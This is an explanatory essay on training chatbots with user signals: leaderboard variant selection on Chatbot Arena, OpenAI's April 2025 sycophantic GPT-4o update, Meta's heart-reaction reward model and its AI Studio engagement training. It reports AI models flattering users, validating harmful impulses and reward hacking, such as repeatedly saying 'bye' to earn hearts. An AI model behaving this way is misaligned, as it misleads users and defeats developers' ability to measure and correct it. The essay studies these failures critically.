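In April 2025, Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick. The launch announcement advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different model. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

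LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that when LMArena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

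Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". The votes were probably sincere, since people comparing two anonymous answers did choose the chatty one. The score misled readers because it belonged to a model they could not get. Arena now requires developers whose models appear on the leaderboard before release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical to the one it tested.

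### Choosing the best of many variants

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Google had tested ten in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories had tested none. Several of the researchers had a stake in the matter because they worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. Others came from universities and a non-profit institute.

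Testing many variants of a model and publishing only the highest-scoring one can inflate the published score even if the variants are equally good. A measured score is the model's true score plus an error, which depends on who happened to vote on which answers. Suppose ten variants all have a true score of 1400, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will, on average, be 1.54 standard deviations above the true score, or about 1415. With 27 variants, the average highest score is about 1420.

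Errors of this size are realistic for a new model. After about 1,200 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's rating still has a standard deviation of 10 points, and Arena can list a model after 1,000 votes. In September 2026, the top ten models were within 15 points of each other.

Cohere tried a small version of this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped, so the gap was noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can keep the 1069 and discard the 1052 benefits from the noise.

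The two sides disagreed more sharply about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues first simulated a gain of about 100 points, then revised it to about 50 for 20 variants. LMArena's simulation gave 11 points for 50 variants after 3,000 votes. In its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the larger figure depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the scores would vary. The arithmetic supports this objection. The top score among 20 equally good variants is expected to be 1.87 standard deviations too high, so a gain of 50 points needs a standard deviation of about 27, much larger than the voting noise after a few thousand votes.

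Real differences between variants could produce such a spread, but then the best variant would be better at winning votes and its lead would persist as new votes arrived, whereas a lead due to luck would shrink. If the ten-variant winner receives ten times as many votes after release as during testing, and the site pools them all, its expected excess falls from 15 points to about 1.4. Arena now marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

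This rule deals with luck but doesn't remove the incentive to tune models for the site's voters. Developers may still test several variants and keep the losing scores private. Willison objected that hiding these scores also deprives the public of useful evidence about how well a company is doing. Llama 4's fall to 32nd place was probably due more to tuning than to luck, since the experimental and public versions wrote in visibly different styles.

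### Unequal access to the data

Private tests also give developers data, because every contest sends them a real user's prompt. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of contests. LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any developer may submit variants if there is capacity.

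LMArena also disputed a figure of about 9% for open-source models, saying that open models accounted for 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues counted only fully open-source models in the 9%. Adding their separate share for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

To measure how much training on arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, with arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. In order of increasing arena data, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Their scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no arena data to 65.9% with the most.

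The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the "112%" gain for which the paper became known. LMArena objected that the test used a fixed set of prompts and no human voters, so it did not show a gain on the live site. Singh and colleagues counter that ArenaHard rankings correlate at 98.6% with the site's own. But that correlation comes from comparing different models and may not hold for a model trained on arena conversations. Familiarity with the prompts should still help on the live site, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month. The experiment trained the models to imitate example answers and did not use the votes as preference data, so it does not show how much the votes would have added.

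## Reaction buttons: thumbs in ChatGPT and hearts in Meta AI

Visitors to Chatbot Arena know they are judging models, whereas people using an ordinary chatbot want help with something. A few of them tap a thumb or a heart on an answer. These taps are easy to collect and come from the product's own users, but most answers get none. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on thumb ratings, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI published few figures about this, but Meta published many more about a similar experiment, in which it trained its assistant, Meta AI, to earn hearts.

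### The GPT-4o update

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, and GPT-4o was its default model. To update GPT-4o, OpenAI tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one new version. The reinforcement-learning stage used several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also changed how the model used fresh data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

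For example, suppose a user shares a weak business plan and, using invented numbers, the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With a weight of 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.2 on the thumbs reward, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, so training now favours flattery even though neither reward's scores have changed.

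OpenAI says that each of the changes may have contributed to the sycophancy, and that memory made it worse in some cases. But in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams concluded that the cause was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. Neither account describes the most direct test, which would have been to retrain the model without the thumbs reward and keep everything else unchanged.

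The thumbs reward added in April also cannot fully explain the sycophancy, because the late-March version that OpenAI went back to was sycophantic too. In a post quoted by Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Thumbs may still have contributed earlier, since *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident, describes them as a regular part of how it teaches its models.

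The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone the next day. Users complained at once. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Some of the behaviour was more worrying than flattery. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a quick fix. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day.

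### Why OpenAI released it

The new version did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test that measured thumb ratings, choices between two answers, and usage. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on the same feedback as the training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter more and get more thumbs-ups in the test. The test could not show whether the extra approval reflected better answers.

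Some of OpenAI's expert testers told colleagues that the model "felt" slightly off, although several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

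Users in the A/B test liked a model that many people complained about a few days later. OpenAI blames this on its focus on short-term feedback, which did not account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, someone who enjoys one compliment may be irritated by the tenth in a day. The two groups may also have differed. The people who complained online were a small, vocal minority of users, and most users may have gone on liking the model. That would not make the update a good one, since users who enjoy being encouraged in a bad decision have little reason to complain.

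### OpenAI's later use of feedback

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and, in some cases, to run an early trial with volunteers. In May 2025, its release process did not yet include its research on emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which compares versions from August and October 2025, includes new tests for emotional reliance.

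The most direct change to training came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal to discourage it. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. If OpenAI used the same scoring method for training and testing, some of this improvement could come from the model learning to flatter in ways the method doesn't detect.

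OpenAI still trains on users' signals, but the system card describes a narrower use for them. GPT-5 includes a router that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI trains the router on signals such as when users switch models and which answers they prefer, along with measured correctness. The router doesn't write answers, so the worst it could learn about flattery is to send people to whichever model gives more flattering answers.

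In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it has "changed how we use feedback" and is improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return rates are a longer-term measure than thumbs ratings, but they would not have stopped the April update, which had raised daily returns in the A/B test.

OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had brought back GPT-4o for people who missed it, then retired it in February 2026, according to TechRadar's *Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity* (2026).

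OpenAI has since found a use for reactions that doesn't involve reward. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had reasoning models search past conversations for users whose mood got worse and work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec. In one, ChatGPT had supplied a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows when the user may have wanted to clear only some cells. The user's dismay revealed a mistake that would have been hard to spot from the code alone. Sheahan stresses that users' mood is a way to find faults, not a training target. The method should work less well for sycophancy, because flattery tends to improve the user's mood.

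### Turning hearts into a reward

Meta AI users can press and hold a message and choose a heart. Han and colleagues tested whether hearts or thumbs better predicted which new users would still be active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They controlled for factors such as how many prompts each person sent on the first day. Users whose share of hearted messages was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and the same difference in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds.

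These differences are small. For someone who sends ten prompts on the first day, ten percentage points means one extra heart. If that person otherwise had a 50% chance of staying, 8% higher odds would raise that chance to about 52%. The result also does not show that earning a heart makes anyone stay, because people who already like the product may be more inclined both to give hearts and to return.

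Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so a classifier trained on ordinary traffic could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". Han and colleagues therefore upsampled messages with hearts, so that they made up 10% of the million training examples instead of 0.1%. Collecting 100,000 hearts at the natural rate takes about 100 million messages.

Each example contained the answer, the user's prompt and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. Han and colleagues used these examples to train a small language model as a yes/no classifier, called P[Love], to estimate the probability that a user would give an answer a heart.

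Upsampling makes the estimated probabilities much too high. In the training data, the odds of a heart were 1 to 9. In real traffic they are 1 to 999, which is 111 times lower. To recover the true odds, we divide the predicted odds by 111:

true odds = predicted odds / 111

A prediction of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, corresponds to true odds of 1 to 111, a probability of about 0.9%. A prediction of 10% corresponds to the ordinary rate of 0.1%, and a prediction of 90% to about 7.5%.

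The correction never changes which of two answers has the higher score, so it isn't needed for choosing between them. But it can change which of two models has the higher average. Suppose one model's answers all get a prediction of 50%, while half of another model's answers get 5% and half get 90%. The first model has the higher average prediction, 50% against 47.5%. After correction, the first model's expected heart rate is 0.9% and the second's is 3.8%. A developer comparing two models by their average predictions should therefore correct each prediction before averaging.

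### What the classifier could predict

Han and colleagues took pairs of messages from later conversations, one with a heart and one without, and P[Love] scored the hearted message higher about 85% of the time. Some of this success probably came from recognising situations where hearts are common. A classifier can learn that people who have just written "thank you so much" often give hearts, but this doesn't help it decide which of two replies to the same person is better.

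A separate experiment suggests that single-answer labels can still teach a model to compare answers. Han and colleagues took a public set of pairwise comparisons and kept only one answer from each pair, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". A classifier trained on these answers was only about 3% less accurate at ordering pairs than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full comparisons. Live feedback is harder to learn from, because a missing heart is much weaker evidence of dislike than a rejection.

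P[Love] was very good at forecasting how a new model would change the rate of heart reactions. Han and colleagues averaged P[Love]'s scores for each of ten past versions of Meta AI on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the averages with the change each version had produced in its A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the underlying correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99, which is still strong.

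Meta had not trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts, and the correlation may not hold for a version trained to do so. Han and colleagues also found that P[Love] distinguished poorly between true and false answers. They recommend using it to screen new releases only alongside separate checks of factual accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

### More hearts at the expense of helpfulness

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models. Two scored helpfulness and safety, based on annotators' comparisons, and the third was P[Love]. For each prompt, the policy wrote four answers, and training favoured the best one. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then received at least a million prompts from real users in an A/B test.

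| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate in the A/B test | about 0.1% | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The percentage gains in hearts start from a very low rate. Users gave roughly 1,000 hearts per million prompts to the first version, 1,097 to the second and 1,280 to the third. Han and colleagues calculate that the smaller gain could be anywhere from 0.7% to 18.7% and the larger from 18.7% to 37.4%. These ranges assume that every prompt is independent. If a few users gave many of the hearts, the real uncertainty is greater.

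Han and colleagues describe the loss in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but the gaps between the scores are easier to interpret. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer to the second version's about 52% of the time. For the third version, the gap of 0.25 means they would prefer the original's about 56% of the time, which is a moderate loss.

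Helpfulness fell even though answers that earned hearts also tended to be more helpful. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to competition for a fixed amount of training. Helpfulness kept its weight of 0.7, but the total weight rose from 1.0 to 1.3, so its share fell from 70% to 54%. OpenAI's primary reward may have lost influence in the same way, without anyone deciding to reduce it.

Answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The extra hearts did not come from longer answers, which had helped models in PRISM-X and on Chatbot Arena. Average length changed by no more than 2%, and Han and colleagues had checked that length barely affected P[Love].

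### Why the model kept saying "bye"

The version with the greatest weight on hearts also learned to end conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and did so again each time the user typed more. When another user greeted it, it replied that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

This happened because people often give a heart at the end of a good conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. These people were already satisfied and about to leave, which led to both the farewell and the heart. P[Love] learned only this correlation. A policy trained on its scores can easily produce a farewell, but doing so doesn't improve the conversation that came before it.

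The farewells are the most visible form of reward hacking here, but they account for little of the 28% gain. Their share of messages rose by about two percentage points. Even if every new farewell received hearts at twice the average rate, as the old ones did, the overall rate would rise by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone, which is harder to classify as an improvement or as reward hacking.

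Part of it could also come from how Meta counted. The A/B test measured hearts per prompt. If a user sends ten prompts and gives one heart at the end, the rate is 10%. If the assistant ends the same conversation after five prompts and the user still gives one heart, the rate doubles to 20%, although the user is no happier. Counting hearts per user or per conversation would avoid this problem.

Han and colleagues limited the hack by choosing a smaller weight. The version with a weight of 0.1 said "bye" more often than the original but did not repeat it at every turn. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness, which would allow a farewell where the user expects one. Meta later decided against training its AI characters directly on such signals. Rewards unrelated to users' reactions can produce similar habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*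 traces some GPT-5 models' frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward that favoured such words.

### Silent users and proper refusals

Users gave hearts to one message in a thousand, so the preferences of people who don't use the button have almost no influence. Those who do use it aren't a random sample of users. The conversations in which they use it aren't a random sample either, since hearts clustered in emotional conversations with the assistant, recommendations and personal writing.

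Suppose 10% of messages belong to companionship chats and 0.5% of those get hearts, compared with 0.056% of all other messages. The overall rate is then about 0.1%, and about half of the hearts come from companionship chats. A classifier trained on these hearts learns what a likeable answer looks like largely from those chats, but developers then apply its scores to questions about tax or medicine.

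Users who are refused help with something dangerous rarely respond with a heart, so P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. Filtering these conversations out of the training data made little difference, so Han and colleagues kept them and relied on the safety reward to compensate. It did so only partly, since both versions trained on hearts gave unsafe answers slightly more often than the original model.

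### How people judge sycophantic advice

Neither company tested how its model's new behaviour affected the users who liked it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this for advice about personal conflicts. The researchers first measured how often 11 widely used models endorse what a user has done. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. In one case recounted by The Decoder, someone asked about hanging rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

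Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict from such a Reddit post and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other.

In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic model felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

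People nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. Many described the model as "objective" or "fair". A user who mistakes agreement for impartial advice will give it a sincere thumbs-up, so screening out careless or dishonest feedback would not remove this bias.

The live experiment found a modest gap of 0.46 points in quality ratings, but training could amplify it. Judging from the margin of error, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a random person's rating of the sycophantic model would exceed another person's rating of the critical one about 59% of the time. If this were the only reward, and β were 0.1 as in the earlier rug example, a policy that initially gave both kinds of answer equally often would end up giving the sycophantic kind more than 95% of the time. Real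 systems have other rewards that counteract this effect, as OpenAI's primary reward did until the April update weakened it.

Making a model sound less friendly would probably not help. Cheng and colleagues varied whether replies were warm or machine-like and found no clear difference in how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not protect them from its influence. A more cheerful assistant is also not necessarily more sycophantic, and Han and colleagues did not measure whether Meta's agreed with users more often.

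Cheng and colleagues compared endorsing replies only with disapproving ones, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may be due to criticism. In the live experiment, no outsider judged who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel more confident. Most of the outcomes were intentions that participants reported just after a single exchange. It is not known how many of them later apologised, or whether using the model for longer would have changed their opinion of it.

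## Whether the user keeps talking: Meta's AI characters

Most chatbot messages get no heart or thumb, but after every message the user either replies or doesn't, so replies give developers far more data than reactions do. Meta used replies as one of several signals in developing the model behind AI Studio, where people create characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the model from March 2024 to March 2025, seven from before the public launch in July 2024 and eight from after it.

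### The development cycle

Meta's goal was engagement, meaning how often and how much people use the characters. Training can't maximise engagement directly, because nobody can calculate how a small change to the model's parameters would affect next week's visits. Nie and colleagues instead used reward models as a substitute, and repeated the same steps for each version of the model.

Meta's team took recent conversations, filtered them for safety and privacy, and removed near-duplicates. They reserved at least 10% of the sample for opening turns and limited any one character to 3%. Trained annotators then compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. To keep the reward models from learning superficial patterns, the team filtered the pairs by how much the two replies differed in length and number of emojis.

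Meta trained two reward models on the comparisons. One scored each reply separately, while the other read two replies together and picked the better one. Smaller classifiers, trained on real users' behaviour, predicted how users would respond. The policy first learned to imitate high-scoring replies, then went through a short round of DPO and a longer stage of reinforcement learning. A seven-day A/B test compared the resulting model with the version in use.

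The team had to keep collecting comparisons because the reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 correctly ordered 61% of pairs from annotators' live chats in its latest batch. On the October batch its accuracy was only 50%, no better than guessing.

### Five signals and two measures of success

Nie and colleagues trained classifiers to predict five things a user might do after a reply:

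- send another message within ten minutes, which they call p(continue)
- react with a "love" emoji
- react with a thumbs-up
- react with a thumbs-down
- write feedback about the reply

Only p(continue) is a behavioural signal, since the other four are deliberate reactions. It provides a label for every message, but the label is ambiguous. A user may reply to complain, or stop because their bus has arrived. In a small study, p(continue) and the thumbs-up prediction agreed well with the annotators' reward model, and Meta kept only these two signals.

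The A/B tests measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the share of days on which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group. Someone active on two days out of seven contributes 29%. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, over the week among users who were active at all.

Depth can be misleading without breadth because it leaves out inactive users. Suppose 50 people send 10 messages each in a week and another 50 send 100 each, for an average of 55. If a new version drives away 25 of the lighter users, the average among the remaining users rises to 70, although nobody has sent more messages and breadth has fallen.

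### The gains and the failure of version 12

The table shows the change in engagement for each version released after the launch. The win rates show how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. "Internal" conversations are those that staff and contractors had with the characters.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
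|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements. Depth rose in every version except 12, but the changes in versions 8 and 9 were small enough to be due to chance. Both measures clearly rose in versions 10, 11, 13 and 14.

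Some of these gains came from new features. Version 9 let users request images, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, as much as version 9 gained in total. In version 10 the characters began to send images unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main source of that version's gain. Recent data also helped. In a separate A/B test, reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest model's conversations produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the same training on prompts from older versions.

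Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on user conversations, but it did worse than its predecessor on internal conversations. A real improvement should have shown up in both. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted, meaning it had learned to exploit the reward model's errors on the kind of conversations used to train it.

The divergence alone did not prove this, because users and staff may want different things, and version 12 might have suited users better and staff worse. But real users engaged slightly less with version 12 in the A/B test, which ruled out that explanation. The reward model that compares replies in pairs did not reveal the problem, since it favoured version 12 on 66.8% of user prompts. It had learned from the same comparisons, so it probably had some of the same faults.

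The team then set a limit of 65% on win rates, with 60% as the ideal, and began to treat a large gap in win rate between the two kinds of conversation as a warning. Nie and colleagues say that later versions kept to the limit, but they report 68.1% for version 14 on user conversations, and that version had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded 65% and did well. The gap seems to be the better warning sign, because it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. Any exact threshold is still a guess, because there was only one failure to learn from.

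### Four biases in users' signals

Nie and colleagues found four biases that make users' signals risky as training targets. One is delayed feedback. Suppose a user asks a character for help choosing a present for her father, and the character asks what he enjoys. She answers without rating the question, then gives a thumbs-up to the suggestion that follows. The question made the good suggestion possible, but the data shows no positive feedback for the question. A classifier trained on such data favours long answers over clarifying questions.

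Users give extra approval to parting messages. This ending bias affects thumbs-up ratings as well as hearts, and training on hearts led Meta AI to keep saying "bye". The p(continue) signal has the opposite bias, because it counts the last message of every conversation as a failure, even if that message was an appropriate goodnight to someone who needed to sleep.

The ratio of positive to negative labels also differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 3% of romantic messages and 0.5% of images. A classifier can then make fairly accurate predictions by recognising romance, without learning what makes a romantic message good. A policy trained on the classifier's scores might learn to turn ordinary conversations romantic.

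The fourth bias is mood carried over from earlier turns. Happy users react more warmly, so the classifier may score a dull reply to a happy user higher than an excellent reply to an upset one.

Earlier turns can also affect the policy directly. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed emojis from the reward model's input so it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because language models imitate the style of the conversation so far. The team now cleans the training prompts as well as the reward.

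### Why Meta used the signals only for ranking

Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, Meta used p(continue) and the thumbs-up prediction only to help rank replies for rejection sampling, not as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Ranking limits how far a bias can spread. If the policy writes four replies to a prompt and the signal picks one, no reply can become more than four times as likely as before. A farewell that the policy writes 1% of the time can make up at most 4% of the chosen replies. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, as the earlier rug example showed. Even with ranking, though, a bias can grow again each time the cycle repeats.

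Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, compared reinforcement learning with choosing the best of eight replies for Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by their company, Slingshot AI. They used the same reward for both, which combined 26 predictions about users' behaviour, and tested the results on simulated users. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average reply from 116 to 253 words without adding much content, and the simulated users disengaged more often. Choosing the best of eight replies caused neither problem.

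Reward hacking also occurred without reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues also trained policies on pairs of high- and low-scoring replies, and a variant of DPO called IPO produced a policy that kept repeating a filler word. Their model for predicting whether users would return still gave this policy almost as high a score as the best one.

### How much annotators need to agree

Meta trained mainly on annotators' comparisons, which are also noisy. To find out how much this noise matters, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of replies in a sample of user conversations. They trained reward models on three versions of the labels, then tested each model on pairs with one randomly chosen label and on pairs where all three annotators agreed. The table shows accuracy for the model that scores each reply separately.

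| Training labels | Test on one random label | Test on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None from this sample | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels, including conflicts | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Noise in the training labels made almost no difference, but noise in the test labels hid nearly all of the improvement. If 30% of test labels are wrong at random, a model that is right 67% of the time will appear to be right 57% of the time, and one that is right 71% of the time will appear to be right 58%. The four-point gain then looks like less than two points, which is easy to miss.

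A developer who can collect only a limited number of judgements should therefore get one label for each training pair and save repeated reviews for the test set. Unanimous pairs are probably easier to judge than average, so the test results are weak evidence about close calls. Nie and colleagues also warn that training for factual accuracy may need stricter agreement than training for engagement, which is a matter of taste.

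### Does continued use show a preference?

The case for training on engagement is strongest for products that exist to entertain. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) make this case for Chai, an app for chatting with characters, in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They argue that people who enjoy a conversation will continue it and come back, and that annotators find it hard to judge how engaging a reply is. They trained a reward model on signals such as whether users continued, and the app showed the highest-scoring of several replies. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. The retention tests followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days, and people who keep returning for that long are probably getting something they want.

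Replies are weaker evidence than return visits. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used conversations with Meta's earlier chatbot BlenderBot to select, from 20 candidate messages, the one a user was most likely to answer. Crowdworkers liked the selected messages no better than the original chatbot's. The share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5% and that of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, possibly because users write back when provoked. When they instead selected messages likely to get a joyful reply of at least five words, crowdworkers preferred the results and the share of controversial messages halved.

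A deeper objection is that people may enjoy something, keep using it and still wish they didn't. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to eating a whole bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who concludes that the guest wants more may be making things worse. They model a user as an impulsive self, which responds to the next item, and a reflective self, whose preferences count as what the person really wants:

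expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, and W is the value of spending the same time on something else. After each item, q is the probability that the reflective self still wants more, and p is the probability that the impulsive self continues regardless. In each formula, the first term covers the items the reflective self wants, and the second covers those consumed after it would have stopped.

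Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.8. If p is zero, the average session lasts 5 items and the net benefit is 2.5. Raising p to 0.7 lengthens the session to 7.3 items but cuts the benefit to 0.2. At 0.75 the benefit would be negative, so the user would stop coming. A company that watched only session length would see sessions grow steadily longer until the user suddenly left. Sessions also get longer if q rises because the content stays interesting, but then the user benefits, and the company couldn't tell the two cases apart from session length alone.

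This model was designed for feeds of posts and videos and may fit chat less well. A chat user has to write something before the next message arrives, which gives the reflective self a chance to intervene.

Breadth also answers part of the objection. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, so they suggest comparing session length with the number of people who use the product. Meta's depth and breadth measures allow roughly this comparison, and both rose in its best versions, which is real evidence in Meta's favour. However, the model assumes that people can predict how a visit will go, and it leaves out habit. A week is also a short time for users to discover that a product isn't worth using.

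A longer experiment found that people can grow more attached to a chatbot while liking it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a model that either sought a relationship or avoided one, to varying degrees. People rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations nevertheless grew over the month, especially with the relationship-seeking models. These models also made people more interested in future AI companionship, but had no measurable benefit for emotional or social health.

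The lead in engagement shrank by about 0.36 points per session, so roughly 9 points would have remained after the first five weekdays. A seven-day test would have captured most of the initial appeal and little of the decline. But the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot every day, so the experiment does not show how much they would have chosen to use it.

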